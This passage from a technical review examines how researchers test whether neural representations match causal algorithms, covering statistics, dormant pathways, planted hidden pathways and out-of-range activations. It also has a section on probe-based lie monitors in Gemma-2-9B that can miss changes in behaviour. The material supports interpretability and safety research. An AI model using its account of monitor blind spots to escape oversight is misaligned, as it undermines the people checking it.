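of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 1,000 tests, a score of 0.78 then has an error of at most ±0.043. Reducing this to ±0.02 takes about 4,600 tests.

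The formula requires independent tests, and swaps that share an input are not independent. 512 inputs make only 256 pairs with no input in common, and for 256 tests the guaranteed margin is ±0.085. Treating all 261,632 swaps among those inputs as independent would wrongly give ±0.003.

The experimenter also has to correct for picking the best of several locations, because the top score is probably partly luck. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of locations. For 100 locations and 1,000 tests each, this increases the margin of error from ±0.043 to ±0.064. Another option is to score the chosen location on new pairs.

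### Stopping early and choosing cases adaptively

The formula fails if the experimenter keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good, since each check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true average. The simplest version gives the nth check an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²). These allowances add up to δ, so the experimenter can stop at any time. The resulting intervals are wider, ±0.095 after 1,000 tests.

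A second version is usually much narrower. For each possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who bets on the test results at odds that are fair if m is correct. In a fair game, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. The 95% interval therefore excludes every m for which the gambler has done so. If the results vary little, the gambler can quickly win against wrong values. The table shows how many tests each version needed to establish a score of at least 0.90:

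| Claim tested | Measured score | Simple version | Betting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier with 256 of 512 hidden neurons kept | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Digit classifier with 128 of 512 hidden neurons kept | 0.917 | More than 10,000 | 4,725 |
| Circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 |

The first two scores are IIA, and the third is the share of the gap that a restoring swap closes. Betting greatly reduces the number of tests needed in all three cases, but a score close to the threshold still takes thousands.

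Experimenters may also want to test more cases like those that have already failed. This makes the plain average overstate the failure rate, so Asiaee weights each result by how likely the case was under the original distribution, divided by how likely the experimenter was to choose it. Suppose 10% of cases are hard and half of those fail, while easy cases never fail. The true failure rate is 5%. If the experimenter makes hard cases 55% of the sample, the plain average is 27.5%. Weighting each hard case by 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, brings the estimate back to 5%.

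Confidence sequences remain valid as long as the experimenter decides how to choose each case before seeing its result and keeps drawing some cases from the original distribution so that no weight becomes too large.

Adaptive sampling did not reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's experiments. Random sampling took a median of 88 tests to show that one poor abstraction scored below 0.70, while adaptive sampling that focused on past failures took 118. To show that a good abstraction scored above 0.90, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests and adaptive sampling took 3,800. Each median comes from only five runs, but the results suggest that adaptive sampling is more useful for collecting failures to study than for shortening the test.

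A narrow interval applies only to the stated distributions of interventions and inputs. With 256 neurons kept, the digit classifier scored 0.990 when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 0.689 when the chance was 50%. An interval for the score of one of Li and colleagues' groups is valid only if the test inputs were not used to form the group or train its classifier.

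## Checking for false matches and false mismatches

Even a precise score can be misleading. A false match occurs when two representations pass the test although the unmodified network uses them differently, usually because the map or the intervention adds something that the network does not do on its own. A false mismatch occurs when representations that the network uses in the same way fail the test. Most false mismatches arise because the intervention changes only part of what encodes the concept.

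### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The rotation that DAS learns can turn the axes of the activation space but not bend them. A non-linear map can bend them, which would help if a network stores a variable in a form that no flat subspace captures. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, some map aligns any network with any algorithm for the same task. They make five assumptions:

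- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can follow the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

A simplified version of the argument treats the map as a lookup table. The second assumption allows the map to turn each input's activations into two code numbers unique to that input, one for the variable and one for everything else. A swap combines the source's first code with the base's second code. No input has this combination, so the map can send it to any activation, including one that produces the algorithm's predicted answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The map then stores the algorithm's answers, and the network only decodes them.

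Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. Linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to indicate where the variable lies. Flexible maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so their scores gave no such indication. When the network had random weights, the most flexible map still scored over 80%.

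They then tested language models on indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The algorithm's only variable was the order of the names. Flexible maps scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which could not have learned anything about names. The maps also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to solve the task.

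The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The learned maps worked on new sentences but scored poorly when those sentences used names absent from training. Holding out some values of a variable entirely, such as certain names, is therefore a much better check than holding out only sentences.

There is a reasonable case for allowing only linear maps. As the largest Pythia model in the study learned the task, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map's score was near 100% throughout. Allowing only linear maps may also miss few real matches in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so.

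However, Sutter and colleagues could not justify the restriction to linear maps in principle, and even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. A linear map is still a sensible default, but anyone who uses a more flexible one should also report its score on a randomly initialised copy of the network and on values not used to train the map.

### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

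A linear map can also produce a false match. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries x to the output. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swaps have these results:

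| What the experimenter swaps | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row lies halfway between the disconnected neuron, h₁, and the dormant neuron, h₂. The base and source differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but moving along it also changes h₂. This sets h₂ to 2, a value it never takes without the intervention, and the output becomes 5. A search guided only by outputs would not favour h₃ over this direction.

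Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. Earlier work found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in the MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

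The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and how often the model chose the wrong name afterwards. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 47% | 4% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0% |
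| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 141% | 75% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so the researchers removed the part that does not affect three important attention heads. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that the search can create an effect the trained weights do not explain.

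Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part of a direction can lead us to reject a correct direction. In the small network, changes to h₂ and h₃ in the ratio −1 to 2 cancel out, so the part of the h₃ direction that lies along this combination has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this direction gives 1.8 instead of 5.

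This calculation leaves the shortened direction at its new length, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. With rescaling, the swap on h₃ gives 5 again, but so does the swap on the misleading direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the result for h₃. This control therefore fails to identify the right direction in the small network, with or without rescaling.

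Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in this small network, since rotating the hidden layer can swap their roles. In a transformer, the rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, so the small-network example does not refute the GPT-2 result.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because a swap that changes only 4% of answers has mostly failed. The reduction in preference can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50% even though the model's behaviour has barely changed. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so three components with effects of this size could together change it. They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, but Wu and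 colleagues point out that each of those directions was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts.

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues also found hardly any information about name order in the MLP, and they also found a residual-stream direction that changed about 70% of answers. They reject the word "illusion" because they regard these effects as facts about the network's geometry. That is fair, but a direction that works only by activating a dormant pathway is not evidence of how the unmodified network represents the concept.

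### Activations outside their normal range

A dormant pathway is one example of a wider problem, which is that interventions can move activations away from the values the network normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found this with mean-difference steering, SAE reconstructions and DAS in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Swaps can do this even when every swapped value comes from a normal activation. For example, if normal activations fill a disc of radius r, combining one point's horizontal coordinate with another's vertical coordinate can give a point as far as 1.41r from the centre.

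Some of these departures are harmless, because later layers ignore the directions in which they occur. Others activate neurons that are silent on normal inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with three neurons:

n₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs A if any of them is active and B otherwise. The two A inputs have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the two B inputs have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third neuron is inactive on all four.

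Mean-difference steering adds the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). On the first B input, this activates only n₃, a neuron that the network never uses on these inputs without steering. On the second, it activates n₁, as one of the A inputs does. Both answers change to A, so the intervention scores 100%, even though one of the two changes comes from n₃.

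This may be acceptable if the experimenter only wants to control the answer, but not if they want to explain how the network normally reaches it. Even for control, the effect may depend on context. In an extension of the example, the same intervention gives A in some contexts and a third answer, C, in others.

In a real network, nobody knows which successful interventions work through the right mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could affect the answer when an intervention produced unusual activations. If a successful intervention failed once the researchers switched the pathways off, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

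They used two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that", and choosing a singular or plural verb. They then compared methods for distinguishing successes produced by the wrong mechanism from genuine ones, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A check that measured how far the altered activation lay from its nearest normal neighbours scored only 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task. Successes that used the wrong mechanism were closer to normal activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a planted pathway lets a small change flip the answer. A small distance from normal activations is therefore only weak evidence that a success is genuine.

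A better check uses later layers. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron in normal runs that gave the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while holding each one within its range, and measured how much of the preference for the answer disappeared. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. On the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. More elaborate versions helped in some cases, but none was reliable in all of them.

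DAS often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the more visible kind of pathway. For verbs, the figure was at most 7% in GPT-2 but up to 76% in the largest Qwen model. Over-strong swaps were also a problem. Liu and Chen trained DAS before planting the pathways, then applied its swaps at 0.2 to 4 times normal strength. In the three larger models, 31% to 63% of the pronoun successes relied mainly on those pathways.

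These pathways were built to be easy to trigger, so the percentages do not measure how common the problem is in ordinary models. Without planted pathways, the later-layer check flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions. This is reassuring about the visible kind, because the check detects 80% to 94% of those cases, but the check detects under 3% of the kind that stays in range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the check flagged about 30% of DAS's successes on verbs when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most likely direction and a few main components of the activations.

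Adding a penalty to the search can help. Grant and colleagues penalised DAS for producing activations far from the average of real activations with the intended values. A small penalty brought the activations closer to normal without lowering IIA. Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in later layers of GPT-2. On the pronoun task, this cut the share of successes that relied on visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%.

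Another useful control is to make an equally large intervention somewhere else. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions at two neighbouring tokens moved the activations about equally far from normal but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a hidden pathway at one of the tokens remains possible.

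### Output measures that miss part of the change

An intervention can improve the chosen measure by changing something that the measure does not capture. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied a method that weakens a language subspace in a model's middle layers and strengthens it near the output, on the theory that differences between languages interfere with reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 250 maths problems in each of 11 languages and recorded whether each answer was correct and in the language of the problem.

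| Intervention | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten dimensions, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One dimension, full strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The second row shows the setting with the highest accuracy. Judged by accuracy alone, it improved the model's reasoning, but it also put about a fifth of the answers in the wrong language. The third row shows a small improvement on both requirements together. Part of that improvement may be luck, since this setting was the best of 37.

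Punglia and colleagues then left the activations unedited and changed only the language of the prompt's worked examples and answer cue. Averaged over the nine languages other than English and Chinese, switching them to English raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered the share of answers in the right language by 65 points, while switching them to Chinese raised accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered that share by 95. Accuracy can therefore rise by a similar amount without editing the language subspace, which weakens the case that the edit worked by removing interference.

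Prompting can also reduce language switching. Another model, GLM-Z1, improved its accuracy from 70.8% to 74.6% when the prompt included English examples and an explicit instruction to answer in the problem's language. It also used the right language more often, 97.0% of the time compared with 94.5% before.

Before running a test, the experimenter should list what the intervention is supposed to leave unchanged, then score each answer on both requirements. With separate averages, the experimenter may not notice that the correct answers are the ones in the wrong language. It also helps to look for a simpler way to produce the same score, as Punglia and colleagues did with the prompts.

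### Redundant carriers and incomplete removal

Ablating a component that carries a concept may have no effect if another part of the network carries the same information. Suppose the threshold network has two neurons that both hold the sum, and the output depends on the larger value. Setting either neuron to zero doesn't change the output, so someone who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Setting both to zero makes the output 0 for every input.

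Swapping only one of the two neurons can also mislead. It gives the predicted output on 63 of the 81 pairs of inputs. In the other 18, the output should fall from 1 to 0 but stays at 1, because the other neuron still holds the base's higher sum. Failures that all go in one direction are a useful sign of redundancy. If the output depended on the smaller of the two values instead, each neuron would seem individually necessary when set to zero.

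A backup component may also be inactive until the original is ablated. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which later components that are normally dormant became active and compensated for an ablated one. To measure the original component's contribution, the experimenter can hold the later components at their values from the normal run so that they cannot compensate. Repeating the ablation without this restriction shows how much the behaviour as a whole depends on the component.

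Name order in GPT-2 is a real example of a variable spread across several attention heads. Wu and colleagues looked for it in each head of layer 8 and got an IIA of 0% for every one. The two most important heads together scored under 20%, while the layer's full attention output scored about 48%.

The important heads were found by leaving out one at a time, ranking them by how far the score fell, and then adding them back in that order. For 12 heads, this takes about 24 tests, while testing every possible combination would take 4,095. But leaving out one head at a time can miss perfect substitutes, as in the example with two sum neurons, so pairs with similar activations also need to be tested together.

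The strict scoring may also explain some of the zeros. A head that moves the logit difference a third of the way towards the other name may never change the answer, in which case its IIA is 0%. Both strict and graded scores are worth reporting, because strict scores tend to miss heads that carry only part of the information and graded scores can make a trivial effect look important.

The same problem arises with token positions. In one case, a model's information about what a character could see moved only when the experimenters swapped two sets of tokens together. Testing positions together can also provide evidence that a variable is not spread across them. Wu and colleagues searched 16 earlier token positions together in layer 7 and found an IIA of only 3%, which suggests that name order was not spread across those positions, at least not along a single direction.

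An ablation may also leave much of the concept in place. Punglia and colleagues removed their language subspaces and tested whether a linear probe could still identify the language. Probes trained before the removal often did badly, with accuracy as low as 24% at the layers the paper highlights, but probes trained after it scored over 99.7%. If behaviour had stayed the same after this ablation, that would not have shown that the model ignores language, because information about the language was still available to it.

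The new probe is a good check on whether the experimenter removed the concept, but like any probe, it does not show that the network uses what remains.

### Unequal intervention strengths

Two features with the same role can appear to differ because the experimenter changes one more than the other relative to its usual activation. Suppose a broad feature usually peaks at an activation of 30 and a narrow one at 6. Adding 6 to each raises the broad feature by a fifth of its usual peak and the narrow one by its full usual peak. The narrow feature may then seem much more powerful.

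One solution is to scale each push by the feature's own peak. In a study of how models represent an assistant and other characters, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, steered with

x_new = x + αm d

where d is the feature's direction, m its highest activation in the data, and α the strength. They used α = 2 and α = −2 to make the effects easy to see. This treats features more equally, but adding twice the highest recorded activation is likely to push the network outside its normal range. For comparing features, values of α below 1 are safer, even if the effects are harder to see. The peak can also come from one unusual input, so a high percentile may be a better choice for m.

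The output scale can create a difference too. An intervention that adds 2 to the logit difference between two answers raises the probability of one answer from 0.50 to 0.88, but from 0.95 to only 0.99. Two features with the same effect on the logits may therefore seem to have very different effects on probability if the experimenter tests them on different prompts.

Using the same prompts and several strengths avoids most of these problems. If one feature's effects at strengths 1, 2 and 3 resemble the other's at 2, 4 and 6, the features probably differ only in scale. If one feature makes an answer more likely at every strength while the other makes it less likely, rescaling cannot explain the difference. Pushing in random directions, as *HiPACE* does, shows how much change to expect from the size of the push alone.

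### Several accounts that pass the same test

Even a sound intervention may support more than one algorithm. The threshold network adds a and b and checks whether the sum is at least 3. Another algorithm multiplies them and checks whether the product is at least 2. Since a and b can only be 0, 1 or 2, both algorithms give the right output for all nine inputs.

The two algorithms also make the same predictions for swaps. Whether the variable is the sum or the product, replacing its value in the base with its value from the source should produce the source's output. The sum neuron therefore scores 81 out of 81 for both algorithms, although the network never multiplies anything. These are all the possible pairs, so there are no more to test that could distinguish the algorithms.

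The abstraction map does distinguish them. The inputs (1, 1) and (0, 2) have products of 1 and 0, but the sum neuron is 2 for both, so no map from this neuron could recover the product. IIA does not detect this because it compares only outputs. It is therefore useful to also check that the proposed location determines the variable's value, even though being able to read a value is not enough on its own.

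Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that such ambiguity is common in small networks trained on simple logical functions, where they could enumerate every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms aligned with one network, and one algorithm aligned with different subspaces. This is strong evidence that the standard tests do not guarantee a unique explanation, but it does not show how much ambiguity would remain in a large model performing many tasks, where an explanation has more behaviour to account for.

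The theory does not guarantee a unique alignment either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that a network and an algorithm can have several valid alignments. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under intervention does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. Requiring a separate block of low-level variables for each high-level variable rules out explanations that use the same neurons for two high-level variables, but more than one division into blocks may still pass.

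Researchers disagree about how serious a problem it is that several abstractions can fit the same network. Wu and colleagues regard this as a normal consequence of the theory. For example, a network that computes x − x + x copies its input, and one can describe the copying in two ways. Some accounts are also compatible because one is a coarser version of the other. But an account in which the network adds conflicts with one in which it multiplies, because the two make different predictions for larger numbers.

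The most useful response is to list plausible rival accounts before the test and look for an input, intervention or output on which they disagree. If a network accepts larger numbers, inputs of 3 and 0 separate an algorithm that computes the sum from one that computes the product, because the sum is 3 but the product is 0. If no available test separates two accounts, the experimenter should report that the result supports both.

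### Errors, symptoms and controls

| Error | Typical symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The map is too flexible | It also scores well on a network with random weights | Use a linear map, and test on values absent from training |
| A subspace swap uses a dormant pathway | Swapping the whole component has little effect | Compare with the whole component, and remove the disconnected part |
| Activations leave their normal range | The effect disappears when later neurons stay within their usual ranges | Reduce the strength, penalise unusual activity and test several contexts |
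| The output measure is too coarse | The main score improves while another requirement fails | Score all requirements together on each answer |
| Several parts carry the concept | Ablating one has no effect, but ablating them together does | Test parts jointly, and hold later components fixed |
| The ablation is incomplete | A newly trained probe can still read the concept | Remove more of the concept, then repeat the behavioural test |
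| Intervention strengths are unequal | The features' ranking changes with strength | Scale by normal activations, and compare several strengths |
| Several explanations fit | A rival algorithm gets the same score | Test where their predictions differ, and check the abstraction map |

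## Using the result in interpretability research

Researchers usually compare representations to answer a further question, such as whether a monitor reads something the model relies on, what role a feature plays, or whether they can edit a network through a summary of its concepts. Passing the test supports a different claim in each case.

### Monitors built on probes

A probe can monitor a model's activations and raise an alarm when they indicate, for example, a lie. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model received factual statements on topics such as cities and inventors, with an instruction to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly at the last prompt token in layer 20, scoring 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

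The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's. The other measured how much a small change in the feature would move the logit difference between "True" and "False". The top 100 features on each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then ablated equally large sets of features and counted the answers that flipped:

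| Test | High on both rankings | High for the probe only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 features, average of five samples | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 28 features, ranked on half the statements and tested on the rest | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The paper's headline flip rates are 27% for features high on both rankings (in a set of 54), 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The held-out test is a fairer guide, and its gap between 12.2% and 8.5% is modest. Probe-only features still flipped about eight times as many answers as random ones, so they influence answers as well as serving as readouts.

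A comparison of sets of 16 features also recorded how much the probe's reading changed:

| How the researchers chose the 16 features | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Effect of a small change on the answer | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

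The best set of features came from the probe's reading and the features' activations, without any information about the model's answers. Each feature contributes its activation times its overlap with the probe to that reading. A feature with an overlap of 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.05, while one with an overlap of 0.1 and an activation of 10 contributes 1. Ranking by overlap alone would put these two in the wrong order, so a feature's direction isn't enough to infer whether it matters. Ablating the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, which shows that this direction does affect behaviour.

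A monitor only has to predict behaviour, so it can work even if the model doesn't use the information the monitor reads. But the features high on both rankings flipped 12.1% of answers while changing the probe's reading by only 4.9%. A monitor built on this probe could therefore miss some changes in behaviour, though this evidence is indirect because 4.9% is an average and the reading may have changed more on the statements whose answers flipped. A monitor is worth testing before use, by intervening to change the model's behaviour and checking that the monitor's reading changes too.

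The experiment also gives no reason to think that ablating these features makes the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The result covers one model, layer, SAE and task.

### Why a readable direction may have little effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account of why directions that detect a concept may not produce it. They measure the concept by P, the total probability that the model gives to words expressing it. For a small push along a direction,

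change in P ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

- **Capacity** is how much the push spreads the logits apart, measured by the standard deviation of their changes, with likelier words counting for more.
- **Responsiveness** is √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when P is 50% and about 0.1 when P is 1%.
- **Alignment** is the correlation between the logit changes and whether each word expresses the concept. If it is negative, the push makes the concept less likely.

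For example, with a capacity of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.5, a push raises P by about 10 percentage points if P starts at 50%, but by only 2 if it starts at 1%.

The experiments covered 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. The best direction for a concept also depended on the prompt. On average, the best direction for one prompt had at most 40% as much alignment on another prompt as that prompt's own best direction.

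A feature may therefore seem to have no effect because the test prompts made its concept very unlikely, so experimenters should report how likely the concept was before the intervention.

Shafran and Geva also trained "causal probes", which can use only directions that strongly affect the output. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% to 118% across the four models, while accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. This small loss in accuracy is acceptable if the same direction has to both detect and control a concept. However, mean-difference steering often worked about as well.

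Other work has found similar gaps. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered a truth value perfectly, but small pushes along the fitted direction had no effect in two arms of the experiment. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a less clear-cut case in medical language models. Probes detected the models' failures, but fixed steering did not correct them. Erasing the signal reduced performance by 3.6 points, which suggests that the models used it in a way that steering could not exploit.

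### Features for concepts and features for functions

Some features may represent an operation instead of a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* contrasts "value-like" features, which represent fixed information such as Paris, with "pointer-like" features, which support operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. We call these concept features and function features.

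To find concept features in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained a mask to select the SAE features needed to change a city's country. To find function features, they used four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt. They kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and across most of its prompt templates. No feature appeared in both groups.

They then ablated each task's function features together, using only examples that the model had answered correctly. The control sets contained equally many features with similar activation frequency and strength. These are the results for one of the three SAEs:

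| Task | Features ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after ablating controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 5 | 65% | 96% |
| Looking up a label | 9 | 18% | 94% |
| Completing a rule about invented words | 22 | 47% | 96% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 73% | 98% |

This is strong evidence that the selected sets matter for these tasks, though not that every feature in them does.

The researchers removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in every logit, to distinguish the two kinds of feature by their effects. If removing a "France" feature always lowers the logit for "France", the changes point in the same direction and their cosine similarity is 1. If removing a copying feature lowers the logit for "apple" in one prompt and for "car" in another, the changes are perpendicular and their similarity is 0, even though the feature is copying in both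 prompts.

Only 3 of the 239 selected function features (counting repeats across tasks) had effects in one consistent direction, and another 3 had effects within a small subspace. Among the 10,632 concept features with enough data, 14% to 36% showed some low-dimensional structure, depending on the SAE, but only 25 had one consistent direction.

The difference is in the expected direction, but the selection methods may account for part of it. Function features had to be active across prompts with many different answers, which makes them less likely to have a consistent effect on particular words. The mask for concept features selected 12,900 features in one SAE, almost a fifth of its dictionary, and it is unlikely that all of them represent countries.

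For a function feature, the output measure has to change with the prompt. A test of copying should measure the logit of the word to be copied, because a fixed list of words would miss most of the effect. The position variable in the coconut question also needed a prompt-specific measure, because "second option" meant a different letter in each question.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified vectors that make a model perform a task and concluded that they represent functions instead of word meanings. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that these vectors depend heavily on the format of the prompt. Vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

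Opiełka and colleagues also found attention heads that represented a concept consistently across formats. These heads were in similar layers to the ones behind the function vectors, but were mostly different heads. The representation that best drives a task may therefore not be the most abstract one. To show that a representation carries a concept regardless of format, researchers need to test swaps in which the source and base have different formats.

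### Editing a network through a summary of its concepts

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use a high-level description as an editing tool. Their Topological Concept Representation (TCR) summarises how strongly a layer encodes each concept and how the concepts overlap. It works as follows:

1. Score each concept by how much better a linear probe predicts it than a constant guess does.
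2. Erase each concept in turn and measure how much the scores of the others fall.
3. Use these falls to calculate a link between each pair, then build a hierarchy showing how strongly linked the groups of concepts are.
4. Edit the hierarchy, and train a transformation of the activations until the hierarchy computed from them matches the edited one.

Suppose "bird type" scores 0.6 and "background" scores 0.8. Erasing background lowers the bird type score to 0.3, a fall of 50%. Erasing bird type lowers the background score to 0.6, a fall of 25%. The average fall, 37.5%, times the smaller score, 0.6, gives a link of 0.225. To disentangle the concepts, the experimenter lowers this link while keeping both scores. With 20 concepts there are 190 links, but the hierarchy needs only the 19 at which groups join.

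Pont and Garth tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of birds appear on their usual background, so a classifier can do well by using the background instead of the bird. They wanted to erase the background and still classify the bird. They used TCR to disentangle the concepts, then applied existing erasure methods, including LEACE, which removes the information a linear probe can use.

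| Method | Accuracy on the worst group | Background still readable by a non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.5 | 79.8 |
| LEACE | 13.7 | 74.6 |
| TCR, then LEACE | 74.5 | 78.6 |

The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. In the last column, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Disentangling before erasure raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points across four datasets and seven erasure methods. Most of the gain came from two datasets, Waterbirds (53.91 points) and short professional biographies (21.31). The other two gained about 6 points each.

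These are large improvements for anyone who needs to hide a concept from linear classifiers, but they do not show that the concept is gone. On Waterbirds, a non-linear probe could predict the background almost as well after TCR and LEACE as before any erasure. The transformation is a small non-linear network, so it may also do some of the classification. All the accuracy scores came from newly fitted classifiers, so they do not show how the original network's later layers would respond to the edited activations.

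Pont and Garth also used TCR to transfer concepts from a large image classifier to a smaller one during training. They measured "recoverability", the share of variation in the large network's concept values that a linear probe can predict from the small network's activations. With 20 concepts, TCR reached 60.1%, compared with 54.5% for the best existing method. The small network classified images about as accurately with TCR (73.6%) as with the most accurate existing method (73.4%). For a second small network, an existing method outperformed TCR on both measures.

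A gain in recoverability is partly expected, because the training rewarded a closely related score. Even with that gain, the small network may encode the concepts without using them as the large one does. A direct test would ablate or swap the same concept in both networks and compare the changes across image classes. The links in the hierarchy don't establish how the networks use the concepts either. As Pont and Garth point out, the links show how erasing one concept affects a probe for another, not whether one concept causally depends on the other.

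### From the same role to the same concept

Showing that two representations have the same effects in every test does not by itself show that they stand for the same thing. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* explains the philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the part of the network that does the representing, such as a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as fur. Interpretability papers often use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to move from a result about vehicles to a claim about content without an argument.

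*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that neurons can get their content from their causal role. Its example is the same-relation task used to test DAS, with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. The high-level algorithm has a variable for whether the faces have the same expression. If causal abstraction pairs this variable with two neurons, then the neurons together also represent whether the expressions match, because of what sets them and what they affect. The argument assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content.

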